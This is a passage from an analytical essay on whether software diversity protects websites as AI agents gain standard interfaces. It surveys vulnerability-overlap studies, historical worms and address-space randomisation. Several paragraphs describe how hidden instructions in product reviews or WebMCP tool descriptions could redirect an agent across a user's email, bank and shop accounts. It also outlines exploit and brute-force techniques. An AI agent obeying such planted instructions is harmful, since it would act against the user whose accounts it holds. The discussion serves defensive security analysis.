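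The second flaw Schneier saw in the argument against monoculture is that diversity is expensive. An IT department that runs two operating systems needs more expertise, and he thought one system locked down by experts was far more secure than two configured by people who know less. Aucsmith, in his exchange with Geer, made the comparison with an airline, which doesn't buy as many types of aircraft as possible just to guard against a design defect grounding one of them. Crispin Cowan (2003) estimated in a post to the Bugtraq mailing list that defeating two different systems takes an attacker about twice the effort of defeating one, but that deploying two also costs the defender about twice as much.

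On the web, nobody pays for variety as a defence. Each shop pays for its own system, and an attacker who wants all of them has to attack each one separately, so the owners as a group got some protection without buying it. Cowan's even exchange also depends on both sides' costs changing in proportion. If AI makes attacking a second system much cheaper but maintaining one only slightly cheaper, diversity becomes a bad bargain for anyone who does have to pay for it.

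The third flaw is that little diversity is possible in practice. South American farmers grew hundreds of varieties of potato, whereas a company might manage two operating systems. Schneier considered two "little better than one". He added that a network is about as secure as its weakest component, so a second system gives attackers another way in. That is too pessimistic for shops whose systems aren't connected to each other. If they split evenly between two unrelated systems, one flaw can reach only half of them, as in the group model.

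Schneier also accepted that some monoculture is unavoidable, because computers that need to communicate have to share protocols such as TCP/IP, which carries Internet traffic, and formats such as HTML. RedMonk had called protocols and open programming interfaces a "necessary monoculture" seven years earlier. In a mailing-list post, Bill Sommerfeld (2003) argued convincingly that a monoculture of implementations is worse than a monoculture of protocols, because most exploitable problems come from coding mistakes and few from the protocol itself. Having many protocols is also risky, since every extra one leaves developers less time to implement each of them properly.

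If Sommerfeld is right, a web where each shop invented its own agent protocol would probably be less safe than one with a common specification and several independent implementations. The danger comes when everyone adopts the specification by loading the same script. His second point is a problem for the agent-friendly web, because a shop may now offer MCP, WebMCP and a shopping protocol on top of its ordinary pages.

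How much monoculture is tolerable also depends on which systems would fail together. Rosenzweig (2021), in *The Cyber Monoculture Risk*, judged the risk manageable for most organisations but not for the government systems behind national defence, and recommended that agencies buy from more than one supplier. He cited a market study that put Microsoft's share of the US government market for office software at about 85%. Rosenzweig disclosed that his consulting firm had clients with interests in the matter. His distinction is still sensible, because a flaw that stops coffee orders for a day would do much less harm than the same flaw in the tools people use to claim benefits.

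### What the Air Force workshop concluded

In 2007 the US Air Force planned to give all its new desktop computers nearly identical software. Birman and Schneider gathered 18 speakers to assess the risk, including academics, a National Security Agency representative and engineers from Microsoft, Google and IBM. They advised the Air Force to go ahead. Their reasons, and the implications for agents, differ for configuration, technology and trust attacks.

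Uniformity helps against configuration attacks. Setting up a computer securely is difficult, so if every machine is different, some will almost certainly be set up badly. With a single approved configuration, experts can take great care to get it right. The participants believed configuration errors were the main source of vulnerability at the time, but they had no data on this and suggested that the NSA could check.

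Agent-facing interfaces should benefit in the same way. Unlike the owner of a home-made MCP server, a shop with a hosted interface doesn't have to work out access keys and confirmation rules for itself. For small sites without security staff, this may be the largest security gain from standard interfaces.

The finding is reversed for technology attacks, which exploit flaws in the software itself. Attackers turn to these flaws once configuration errors become rare, and a monoculture is particularly exposed to them. Birman and Schneider proposed keeping the common software but using tools to randomise the internal details of each copy. They repeated the proposal in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), calling the combination a very sensible defence. The tools of the time didn't work for interpreted languages such as PHP and JavaScript, which are used for much of the code behind websites.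 They would therefore have given no protection against a bug in a widely shared WebMCP script.

Software diversity makes trust attacks worse. Computers inside an organisation usually trust each other more than they trust outsiders. If they run different software, an attacker can break into the weakest one and exploit that trust to reach the rest. Birman and Schneider recommended giving each component only the access it needs, because they knew of no defence that could simply be added on.

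An AI agent can create this kind of trust between otherwise unrelated sites. Suppose an agent can use a shopper's email, bank and favourite coffee shop. Instructions hidden on any one of these could affect what the agent does on the other two, so an attacker would choose whichever is easiest to write on, probably the shop's reviews. Keeping the agent that buys coffee out of the email account would limit the damage.

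Another reason the workshop's participants worried about standards was that diversity is no defence when the problem is an interface's intended behaviour, since every correct implementation inherits it. Birman and Schneider gave the example of web-based email, whose designers added features to display attachments and rich text. Together, these features turned email into a platform that could download and run code. Birman and Schneider thought such standards might eventually be a greater threat than Windows, because they apply across all platforms.

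WebMCP's tool descriptions can contain hidden instructions, and this may be a flaw that better implementations can't fix. If an agent's model can't reliably tell a description from a command, a malicious site can exploit that through any implementation. Someone would have to change the standard or the agents.

Birman and Schneider still thought it would be "foolish" for the Air Force to turn away from standards, and they did not think banning standards was feasible. They advised adopting standards cautiously and working out in advance how attackers might use them. Their conclusions are expert judgements about desktop computers, and they explicitly left servers out of the study. Applying these conclusions to websites seems reasonable, but the workshop did not test whether they hold there.

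### How often competing programs share a flaw

Han, Gao and Deng tested one of the assumptions behind the argument in *On the Effectiveness of Software Diversity*. They examined the flaws published in 2007 in CVE, a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability its own number. After removing rejected entries, they had 6,340 flaws, which they used to check whether programs that do the same job, such as two web servers, have the same flaws.

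Most of their analysis concerns application software, the programs that people install on an operating system. Of the 2,627 entries for these programs, 2,037 affected a single product. The other 590 affected several products and came to 410 distinct flaws once the researchers had merged duplicates. Only 29 of the 410 affected products that offer the same service. Most of the others affected programs that nobody would use as substitutes for one another.

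The researchers found exploit code for 20 of those 29 flaws, and in 14 cases the same code worked on all the competing products. Two programs for handling disc images, MagicISO and UltraISO, both failed when they opened a file containing an overlong file name. Three small web servers hung or crashed when they received many requests for nonexistent pages. Competing programs rarely shared a flaw, but when they did, an attacker could usually use the same code against all of them.

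They also looked at single programs that run on several operating systems. Of 300 randomly sampled flaws, 137 were in such programs, and 116 of those were present on more than one system. The attack code usually had to change from one system to another, because operating systems arrange memory differently and use different numbers to request the same service. Even successive versions of Windows differed in these ways.

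These results support the idea that different software has different flaws. They are less informative about the cost of attacks, because Han and colleagues had in mind a specific defence that runs two different programs side by side, feeds both the same input and treats any difference in their behaviour as a sign of attack. An attacker has to defeat both programs with one input. Someone attacking thousands of separate shops can instead write a second exploit for the second program. In 2007 that took skilled human work. Ni and colleagues' agent now writes some exploits for less than a dollar each, so needing a second exploit still adds to the attacker's costs, but sometimes by very little.

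### Eleven operating systems over eighteen years

Garcia, Bessani and colleagues covered a longer period in *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (2013). They took the flaws recorded for 11 operating systems between 1994 and 2011 in the US National Vulnerability Database, which builds on CVE, and removed vague, disputed or duplicate entries. They then counted how many of the remaining 2,270 flaws each pair of systems shared. In the table below, a locked-down server has no extra applications, and an attacker can reach it only over the network.

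| Pair of systems | Recorded flaws in each | Flaws in common | In common on locked-down servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 560 and 334 | 282 | 40 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 213 and 444 | 66 | 13 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 153 and 279 | 57 | 33 |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 426 and 444 | 17 | 6 |
| OpenBSD and Windows 2003 | 153 and 560 | 2 | 2 |
| Debian and Windows 2008 | 213 and 334 | 0 | 0 |

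Pairs of operating systems differ widely in how many flaws they share. Of the flaws recorded for Windows 2008, 84% also affected Windows 2003 and none affected Debian. Most of this difference arises because systems from the same family reuse each other's code. A company that replaced half its Windows 2003 servers with Windows 2008 would therefore have gained little protection from running two systems. The appearance of websites can also be a misleading guide to how much code they share. Two online shops may look completely different and run on the same platform, or look similar and have no code in common.

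The flaws that crossed between families are the most relevant to standards. On locked-down servers, only seven flaws in 18 years affected four or more of the 11 systems. Three were in TCP, part of the TCP/IP protocols that every networked computer uses, and one was in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. Two others were in old services for logging in to another computer. Garcia and colleagues point out that operating systems often reuse TCP/IP code, so shared code may explain the TCP flaws better than the protocol does. The three TCP flaws let an attacker disrupt a computer but not take data from it.

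The DNS flaw is harder to explain that way. It was probably in the protocol's design, though Garcia and colleagues attribute it to BIND, a popular DNS program. Their list of affected systems includes two versions of Windows, which has its own DNS software. The Air Force workshop warned about this sort of flaw, which writing separate programs doesn't prevent. Such flaws were very rare in this record, which suggests that a standard like MCP is unlikely to have many, but a single one could affect nearly every site that follows the standard.

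Garcia and colleagues also mention a count that looks less favourable to diversity. Rajnovic examined 2,356 vulnerability notes that the American agency US-CERT published between 2000 and 2010, and found that 21% concerned more than one vendor. That is close to the 22% of application entries that Han and colleagues found in several products. Both results are compatible with the low figure for competing programs, because few of the shared flaws in Han and colleagues' data affected products that could replace each other. This is only partly reassuring for website operators, because a site runs many programs at once and a flaw in any of them may be enough to compromise it.

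Neither Han and colleagues' data nor Garcia and colleagues' data goes beyond 2011. If software built since then relies more on common libraries, the overlap between competing products could now be considerably larger.

### Why websites are different

Nearly half of the 2007 entries (2,893) were in what Han and colleagues call web script modules, which are packages such as forums, shopping carts and content management systems that owners install on their web servers. These modules are the closest thing in the data to an agent-facing interface. The researchers judged diversity much less favourably here, finding it generally "not very effective in web applications".

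Three types of flaw made up 70% of these entries. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a site to deliver a malicious script to its visitors. In SQL injection, the site mistakenly runs a visitor's input as part of a database command. In remote file inclusion, a site written in PHP loads and runs the attacker's own code. These attacks seldom involve the operating system, so the same attack usually works on both Linux and Windows servers.

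Some differences did matter. Of 110 cross-site scripting attacks on a public list, 68 affected browsers differently, and complicated SQL injections had to suit the database. Other differences were trivial. For example, an attack that moves through a server's folders needs forward slashes on Linux and backslashes on Windows, but an attacker can try both.

The location of the flaw varied more from site to site. In one recorded case, a guestbook program displayed whatever arrived in the "picture" field of a page called picture.php, without checking it for scripts. To attack a different guestbook, an attacker had to find another page with an unchecked field, and could then paste in much the same script. An agent-facing interface removes part of this search because it lists a site's tools and their inputs, often under the same names as on other sites. The code behind each input still determines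 whether it is unsafe. If the sites also run code from the same platform, the attacker has to search only once.

The same records provide some evidence for uniform configuration. Remote file inclusion accounted for 634 entries, a tenth of the flaws in the study, and Han and colleagues note that site owners could easily have avoided it by switching off two PHP settings. Having those settings off by default on every server would have done more against these flaws than any variety in the software.

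In 2010, Jeremiah Grossman of the web security company WhiteHat asked in *Website Monocultures and Polycultures* whether the monoculture argument applied to websites. He defined a monoculture as a site written entirely in one programming language and framework. Most sites weren't, because different teams had added parts over the years in whatever language was popular. He could see no security benefit in the mixture. An attacker inside a company network often has to go through several computers to reach something valuable, and a different system on one of them might be an obstacle. On a website, one SQL injection can expose all the data, so the attacker never has to deal with the rest of the code.

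Grossman guessed that sites written in one language would have noticeably fewer vulnerabilities, but he was still looking for statistics to test this when he wrote the post. His guess concerns variety within a site. Variety between sites could still protect the web as a whole, even if mixing languages made each site weaker. He also assumed that attackers mostly chose their targets individually, apart from occasional worms that used SQL injection on a mass scale. That assumption is much less sound now that software can study each site with little effort.

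His reasoning does apply directly to a site that adds tools for agents, since the tools usually run alongside the ordinary pages and reach the same orders and customer data. *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity* (Rich, 2010), a post on web applications, describes a general trade-off in which diversity makes a single catastrophic failure less likely but adds points at which something can fail. Variety within one site adds points of failure with little of the benefit, because a flaw in either the tools or the pages may be enough to expose the data. An owner can limit the problem by having both use the same well-tested code for logins, payments and permissions.

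### What the records leave out

CVE entries describe published flaws in named products. They omit flaws that nobody has found or that an attacker is keeping secret, which matter most to a site that has patched everything else. Garcia and colleagues cite a study of Fedora Linux in which attackers had exploited 34% of the vulnerabilities before anyone disclosed them.

The records also cover almost no code written for a single website. Han and colleagues found few entries for customised software and warned that this didn't show it was safe, since its flaws are less likely to end up in a public catalogue. This is a serious gap for the question of friction, because websites differ most in their one-off code. The records can show that two shopping-cart packages have different flaws, but not whether ten thousand home-made checkouts do. Securosis, a security research firm, suspected in 2010 that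 variety would make little difference to the kinds of mistake developers make, because flaws such as SQL injection turn up in all software. It thought attackers would need more time for each system but would still get in.

Many configuration and trust attacks leave no entry in the records either. If an owner gives an agent's access key too many permissions, or an agent follows a hidden instruction in a product review, there may be no faulty product to list. The records therefore mostly test the argument about technology attacks, where diversity should help most. They contain almost nothing about configuration errors, which participants in the Air Force workshop believed were more common, or about indirect prompt injection, which may be the greater danger for agents.

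Even for technology attacks, the counts are uncertain in both directions. Garcia and colleagues assumed that one exploit would work on both systems whenever they shared a flaw, which exaggerates the overlap. But the database's lists of affected products are incomplete. For the DNS flaw, they found links to the websites of three operating systems that the entry didn't list as affected. Researchers and attackers also examine widely used software more closely, so a short list of known flaws in an obscure shop system may only mean that few people have looked.

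## The record of worm outbreaks

Vulnerability records show which programs share a flaw, but not how far an attack on it would spread. Worms provide some evidence of that, because a worm succeeds only if the same attack works on many machines without a person adapting it. It must also find those machines and reach them before their owners install a fix. The outbreaks researchers have studied since 1988 differ on all of these points.

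### Worms that exploited common software

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the first worm to cause serious disruption on the Internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. As Eichin and Rochlis (1989) describe in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, it attacked Sun workstations and VAX computers running versions of Berkeley Unix. It got in through a debugging feature in a mail program, a bug in a program for looking up users, and weak passwords. Many computers kept lists of other machines whose users could log in without a password. The worm read these lists to find its next targets and often got into them through the same kind of passwordless login.

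Differences between systems gave some protection. The worm carried one version of itself for Suns and one for VAXes, and neither would run on other hardware. Its attack on the user lookup program worked only on VAXes. But Morris needed only one extra version to reach a second type of computer, so the two types were not isolated groups like those in the epidemic model.

Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. Two MIT officials guessed in a television interview that it had reached 10% of the university's 2,000 computers, and some reporters applied that percentage to the whole Internet to get the popular figure of 6,000. *The internet worm*, another early analysis, put the total at several thousand. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed the worm's code, and Berkeley posted fixes. Meanwhile, many sites had shut down their email because the worm spread through it. This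 delayed some critical messages by up to twenty hours and didn't stop the worm from spreading in other ways.

Code Red, in July 2001, is the closest this history comes to a controlled experiment. The worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, which Microsoft had fixed on 26 June. The first version appeared on 12 July and chose Internet addresses to attack with a faulty random number generator. Every infected computer worked through the same lists, so it mostly tried machines that were already infected or immune, and the worm spread slowly. A second version appeared a week later, identical except that each infected computer tried different addresses. According to Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red*, it infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. Both versions exploited the same flaw in nearly the same population of vulnerable machines, but the second searched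 for them more effectively.

The second version stopped spreading at midnight because its author had programmed it to switch to attacking the White House website. SpaceDaily reported that the site's webmaster escaped the attack by changing the site's numerical address. Machine owners reacted more slowly, and the number of patched machines rose by only about 1.5% a day in the last week of July. The patched share rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm began spreading again on 1 August.

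Many owners may not have known they had anything to patch. The number of infected machines rose at about 8 am local time and fell in the evening, which suggested to Moore and colleagues that many were office desktops whose users didn't know they were running a web server. The researchers questioned whether vendors should switch on such software automatically. Shopify also switched on its agent tools automatically, though it can fix them centrally.

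Slammer spread much faster than Code Red. On 25 January 2003 it began attacking computers that ran Microsoft's SQL Server database or a desktop version of it. The worm fitted into one small packet of data, and an infected machine could send thousands of copies per second because it didn't have to wait for replies. In the first minute the number of infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), by Moore, Paxson and colleagues. Within ten minutes Slammer had reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines. It infected at least 75,000 in total, although Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier.

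Network operators began to block Slammer's traffic within an hour, which relieved congestion but came too late to limit the worm's spread. Blocking was easy because Slammer used a channel that few people needed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) notes that if the worm had travelled as ordinary web traffic, blocking it could have done more damage than the worm itself. A worm that exploited an agent-facing interface would pose this problem, because its requests would arrive through the same channel as customers' orders.

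WannaCry followed the older pattern in May 2017. It searched local networks and random Internet addresses for computers with a flaw in Windows file sharing, used the flaw to infect them, and encrypted their files for ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, although Microsoft had released a fix for supported versions of Windows two months earlier. The outbreak slowed sharply when Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, registered a domain name he had found in the worm's code. Each new copy tried to contact that domain and shut down if it got an answer.

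### Whether rare software is safe

All of these worms attacked widely used software. Before Slammer, according to Moore and colleagues, attackers saw little promise in a worm aimed at 20,000 machines or fewer, because random guesses would seldom find one. Researchers had long predicted that a fast enough worm could infect a small population quickly, and in March 2004 Witty became the first to do so. It attacked a component of firewall and monitoring products made by Internet Security Systems, a far smaller company than Microsoft. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) estimates that about 12,000 computers were vulnerable and that the worm infected most of them in 45 minutes.

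When vulnerable machines are rare, a worm that guesses addresses at random spreads more slowly, but it can make up for this by guessing faster, as Witty did. Only one in 360,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses led to a vulnerable machine. By a rough calculation, an infected machine would have needed about nine hours on average to find a victim at Code Red's speed of about 11 attempts per second. Machines infected with Witty sent an average of 357 packets per second, which cuts the wait to about 17 minutes.

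Slow patching can't explain Witty either, because the worm appeared one day after the company announced the flaw and released a fix, and its victims had taken the trouble to install security software. The economics of attack didn't protect them, because the worm's author doesn't seem to have wanted money. Witty overwrote random parts of its victims' disks, and within 12 hours half of the infected machines had stopped spreading the worm, mainly because they had crashed.

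Researchers disagree about how the outbreak began. Shannon and Moore saw 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds, far too many for one machine guessing at random, and concluded that the attacker had either prepared a list of targets or already controlled some of them. Errata Security (2014) argued that the first victims were monitoring devices that read traffic to huge blocks of addresses, so a packet sent to any address in the block would infect them. Its evidence was scraps of memory that the worm copied from machine to machine. A list of a hundred targets should have left about a hundred different patterns, but there were only two. This is strong evidence against a prepared list, and it means some machines with the same flaw were infected much sooner because they were more exposed.

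The figure of 12,000 may also be too low. *Witty once more* (Mikko, 2004), a post from the security company F-Secure, points out that some machines crashed before they could send much traffic and that firewalls hid others. Even so, the worm could infect only computers that had the flawed component. The software's small user base did little to protect those users once someone decided to attack it, but it kept the outbreak small compared with Code Red.

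Twelve thousand shops on a small e-commerce platform would be no safer than the Witty worm's victims if a worm could find them quickly, although the millions of shops on other platforms would escape. Finding the shops through search engines is easier than guessing addresses, because search engines already list them.

### Santy and the search engine

Guessing addresses at random is a poor way to find vulnerable websites, because many sites can share one numerical address and a forum may be in any folder of a site. The Santy worm, which appeared in December 2004, used Google instead. It attacked forums running phpBB, a free package written in PHP. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *Santy worm defaces websites using php bug* describes how it broke into a forum through a flaw in version 2.0.10 and earlier, searched Google for other vulnerable sites, and tried to infect them. It also overwrote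 the site's pages. A fixed version of phpBB was already available.

Santy is good evidence that making sites easy for software to find can help attackers. Google had indexed the forums so that people could find discussions, and the worm used the same index to find targets. In *Search Worms* (2006), Provos, McClain and Wang expected more attacks of this kind, because defences against random scanning were improving and attackers needed other ways to find victims.

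But the first version of the worm could find targets only through Google, so it stopped spreading when Google began to reject its searches, Roberts (2004) reported in *Google smacks down Santy worm*. Google took four or five hours to block them, according to Tech Monitor's *Worm uses Google to hit thousands of PHP sites*, or a little over six, according to OSNews. By then, the worm had defaced as many as 40,000 sites, an estimate that Search Engine Journal traced to counts from Microsoft's search engine. Millions of sites ran phpBB, so the worm reached a few percent of them at most.

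Reports disagree on how much Google's block achieved. Tech Monitor doubted that it made much difference, since a network worm can run out of targets in less than an hour. Naraine (2004) reported in *Google Nukes Santy Worm, But Threat Remains* that the block effectively stopped the spread. Other attackers soon got around it. Gray (2004) reported in *Santy Worm Moves On* that within a week new variants were using AOL and Yahoo to search for targets, and that the latest had moved from phpBB to other sites that used PHP.

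Agent-facing interfaces could make this kind of search easier. If thousands of sites load the same script to register their tools, anyone who crawls the web can find those sites by looking for the script. The increase in risk may be small for shops on big platforms, since their pages already reveal which platform they use. It is probably larger for a shop with its own unusual software, which would otherwise be hard to group with others. A directory of agent-friendly sites would, like Google's index, help attackers find targets and give its operator a chance to stop them.

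### Worms inside one platform

The Samy worm spread without searching for targets. In October 2005 Samy Kamkar hid a script in his profile on MySpace, then a popular social network. When a logged-in user viewed the profile, the script used their session to add Kamkar as a friend and copy itself to their profile, where it infected the next visitors. It spread to more than a million accounts in less than 20 hours, and MySpace went offline to remove it.

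Every MySpace profile ran on the same site, so Kamkar's worm could spread from one to another unchanged, and MySpace could repair them all centrally. The only important variation was in visitors' browsers. The worm worked only in Internet Explorer and some other browsers that tolerated badly formed code, but most people used Internet Explorer, so this requirement did little to slow it.

Like the Samy worm, WebMCP tools act within a user's logged-in session. A script hidden on a shop's page could already click the shop's buttons, so the tools don't create this danger, but they would save an attacker from working out which buttons to click. On MySpace, that work had to be done only once to reach a million accounts, but without the tools an attacker would have to repeat it for each separate shop.

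The worms that spread through npm in 2025 show how a standard interface can help an attacker. Npm is the public registry from which programmers download packages of JavaScript code. In September, a worm called Shai-Hulud infected some of these packages. When a developer installed one, the worm searched the computer for passwords and for access tokens, which let software act for a user. If it found an npm token, it looked up the developer's other packages and published infected versions of them. The first wave affected more than 500 packages. GitHub, which owns npm, removed them and blocked new uploads that contained the worm, but a second wave in November infected several hundred more.

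The infected packages did unrelated jobs and shared no flaw. Differences in their code did not protect them, because the worm used the registry's ordinary procedure for publishing an update, which is the same for every package. Its adaptation cost in the cost equation was therefore close to zero. This was a trust attack, since the registry accepted anyone with a valid token.

GitHub made it harder to publish packages with a stolen token by shortening token lifetimes and requiring stronger proof of identity. These changes deliberately add friction at the one step where it matters. They leave the standard interface in place, and nobody proposed giving each package its own publishing procedure. Shopify follows the same logic by requiring credentials before an outside agent can create a checkout.

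### What determined how far they spread

The figures in the last column below count different things, so they indicate scale and can't rank the outbreaks exactly.

| Outbreak | What the victims shared | How the worm found them | How long a fix had existed | Estimated reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | Berkeley Unix on two types of computer | Lists on infected computers | No general fix | Several thousand computers |
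| Code Red (second version), 2001 | Microsoft's web server | Random addresses | 23 days | 359,000 computers |
| Slammer, 2003 | Microsoft's database | Random addresses | 6 months | At least 75,000 computers |
| Witty, 2004 | One company's security products | Random addresses | 1 day | About 12,000 computers |
| Santy, 2004 | phpBB forum software | Google searches | About a month | Up to 40,000 websites |
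| Samy, 2005 | MySpace | Visits to infected profiles | No fix | Over 1 million accounts |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Windows file sharing | Local networks and random addresses | 2 months | Over 200,000 computers |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | npm's publishing procedure | Lists of each victim's packages | Not a software flaw | Over 500 packages in the first wave |

Slow patching made several of these outbreaks worse. Slammer would have infected few machines if owners had installed a fix that had been available for six months. But slow patching can't be the whole explanation, because Witty's victims had one day to install a fix and MySpace had no warning.

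Each worm could spread only among victims that had something in common, which was sometimes a procedure or a relationship of trust rather than a piece of code. How much of that population a worm reached, and how fast, depended largely on how it found its targets. The two versions of Code Red are the clearest evidence of this, and Santy's dependence on Google also supports it. Standard agent interfaces could increase the number of potential victims by giving sites more in common, and could also make those sites easier to find.

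Some worms were monocultures too. Every copy of Code Red targeted the same White House address, every early copy of Santy relied on Google, and every copy of WannaCry checked the same domain. This let one person or company interfere with all the copies at once. A worm that used a language model to vary its behaviour might not have this weakness.

These histories are a biased sample because worms that fail usually leave few records. The slow first version of Code Red might be forgotten if the second hadn't succeeded. Many other worms may have died out because systems were too varied, and those failures would be the evidence that variety protects. No outbreak has a matched comparison either, in which the same worm attacked a similar population with more varied software. The two versions of Code Red are close to a matched pair, but they differ in how the worm searched for targets, not in how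 uniform the targets were.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The PHP emergency left plenty of evidence, which is rare when a feared outbreak doesn't happen. In October 2026 the PHP project fixed two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. PHP runs on an estimated 70% of websites. Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) pointed out that the flaws were in PHP itself, so sites built with packages as different as WordPress, Drupal and Joomla could all be exposed.

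According to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026), researchers noticed several bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody could exploit them and nobody fixed them. In 2026 the security company Calif built working exploits with the help of AI. It told the PHP Foundation, which spent months getting patches to the largest web hosts before a public release planned for 21 October. The details leaked a day early. The official advice was to take sites offline until the patch arrived, according to *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026). *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites.

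Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October and reports mass activity soon after the patches came out, but attempted attacks do not always succeed. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) recorded attacks from only nine addresses in the first 48 hours on its honeypots, which are decoy servers that record attacks. Attackers could not actually break into these decoys. A researcher broke into a deliberately unpatched server, baited with $2,000 in Bitcoin, in about 19 hours. As of 26 October, there were still no reports of mass exploitation.

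The outcome had changed only a little by early December. At the end of October, Whittaker wrote that the wave of hacks he had expected hadn't come, though many servers were still unpatched. Sanabria, a security specialist who followed the case into its second week, had seen no evidence of breaches and thought that none of the public exploits worked. A later summary in OffSeq's threat feed reports compromises, including some of Palo Alto Networks devices, and millions of servers still vulnerable, but this is one vendor's brief summary and needs confirmation. In a post-mortem on 3 December, Irei asked whether the episode was a real emergency or "mass hysteria", which suggests that attackers had not taken over a large part of the web.

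The shared fix partly explains this. PHP's developers could repair the flaws for everyone with a handful of releases, and the largest hosts had the patches before most attackers knew what to look for. Whittaker thinks this head start probably prevented many break-ins. It can't explain why unpatched servers also mostly escaped. Restricting access probably mattered less overall. It protected sites while the restrictions lasted, but only a tiny fraction of the sites at risk had them, and organisations like the BBC would have been among the quickest to patch anyway.

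Differences between servers seem to have protected many of the rest. In *I want my Wednesday back* (2026), Luitjes explains that the best public exploit he found had to match the exact PHP version, operating system and processor type. It also depended on how the server divided its work, which varies between sites and is especially hard to predict on busy ones. An attacker who didn't know these details would need a great many attempts, which the owner would probably notice. Luitjes thought the most likely victims were quiet sites with standard settings and no protection against bots.

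This supports Ranum's old objection that machines with the same software still differ. It is also the best example in this history of accidental friction protecting websites, since nobody had varied their servers to stop this attack. The evidence is limited, though. Luitjes says he doesn't develop exploits, and he expects people and AI agents to find ways to reduce the number of attempts. The difficulty of exploiting the flaws also mattered, and nobody has measured how much each factor contributed.

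The same variety hindered defenders. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent patch day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package and how to check that it had installed. Deniz updated more than 300 sites in a day, partly because he already had a list of which servers ran which version.

Three months earlier, on 17 July 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in WordPress, and tools to exploit it were public within hours. According to Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress*, attackers began scanning for vulnerable sites immediately, and the company saw signs of successful attacks on its customers' machines. WordPress is written in PHP, so it runs on fewer sites than PHP does. But the flaw was in WordPress's own code, and Han and colleagues had found that attacks on web packages seldom depend on the underlying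 operating system. A bug in a widely shared WebMCP script would probably be more like the WordPress flaw than the PHP ones, and differences between servers would do little to contain it.

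## Experiments with defences that keep changing the target

The PHP2Shell exploits were hard to use partly because servers happened to differ. Defenders can also create such differences on purpose. Researchers use the term artificial diversity for giving each copy of a program different internal details without changing what the program does. If a tool keeps changing those details so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date, it is called a moving-target defence. Deliberate differences are the easiest kind to study, because researchers can run the same attack with the defence on and off.

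### Shuffling a program's memory

A running program keeps its code and data in memory, where every item has a numerical address. Many attacks on programs written in C and similar languages start with a buffer overflow. The program copies an input into a fixed-size space without checking its length, and an input that is too long overwrites the data stored after that space. That data often includes the return address, where the processor resumes when the current function finishes, so an attacker who overwrites it can control what runs next.

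The attacker then needs to direct the processor to useful code. Modern operating systems prevent newly received input from being run as code, so attackers usually pick code that is already in memory. On Linux, they often choose `system`, a function in the standard C library that runs any command it receives. If every copy of a program loads that library at the same address, an attacker can find the address on their own machine and use it to attack other machines running the program.

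Address-space randomisation removes that shared number. When a program starts, the operating system adds a random offset to the position of each large region of memory, such as the one that holds the libraries, so everything inside a region moves together. If an attacker uses the old address, the processor jumps to a place that holds no code, or into the middle of something unrelated, and the program usually crashes. Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, count a crash as a win for the defender because it exposes no data.

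The attacker can still guess. With n bits of randomness there are 2^n possible layouts. If the layout stays fixed, the attacker can try them in order and rule out each failure. The right one is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, so the attacker needs (2^n + 1)/2 guesses on average, or roughly 2^(n−1). If the layout changes after every guess, failures rule nothing out. Each guess succeeds with probability 1/2^n, and the average rises to 2^n. Constant reshuffling therefore only doubles the attacker's work, as much as one extra bit of randomness would.

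Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tested how long guessing takes. They attacked the Apache web server on a Linux machine protected by PaX, an early version of the defence. Apache had no known overflow, so they added one modelled on a real flaw in an Oracle module. PaX placed the library region at random in one of 65,536 possible positions (16 bits of randomness).

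For each guess, the attacker tried to call a library function that makes a program pause. A wrong guess crashed one of Apache's worker processes and closed the connection at once. Apache then started a replacement with the same layout, so the attacker could rule out that position. A right guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds, which revealed the offset and with it the address of every function in the library. Over ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average, ranging from 29 to 810 seconds.

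This delay is too short to stop a worm. One that doubled every 216 seconds would grow from a single machine to 75,000, about the size of the Slammer outbreak, in roughly an hour. Shacham and colleagues also doubted that crash-monitoring software would help much. If it shuts the server down, anyone who can cause a crash can take the site offline. If it blocks the attacker's address, the attacker can send guesses from thousands of hijacked computers.

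More randomness works far better than more frequent shuffling. With twenty bits, the average attack would have taken about an hour. The researchers expected 64-bit machines to offer at least 40 bits, which would take more than a century to guess at the speed of their experiment. They saw the move to 64-bit machines as the most promising solution. It does rule out this form of guessing, so attackers had to find ways to avoid guessing the whole secret at once.

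### Guessing in pieces

Instruction-set randomisation scrambles a program's instructions with a secret key and unscrambles them just before they run. If an attacker injects code without knowing the key, unscrambling turns that code into nonsense. A four-byte key has 2^32 possible values, so guessing all four bytes at once would take about two billion attempts on average.

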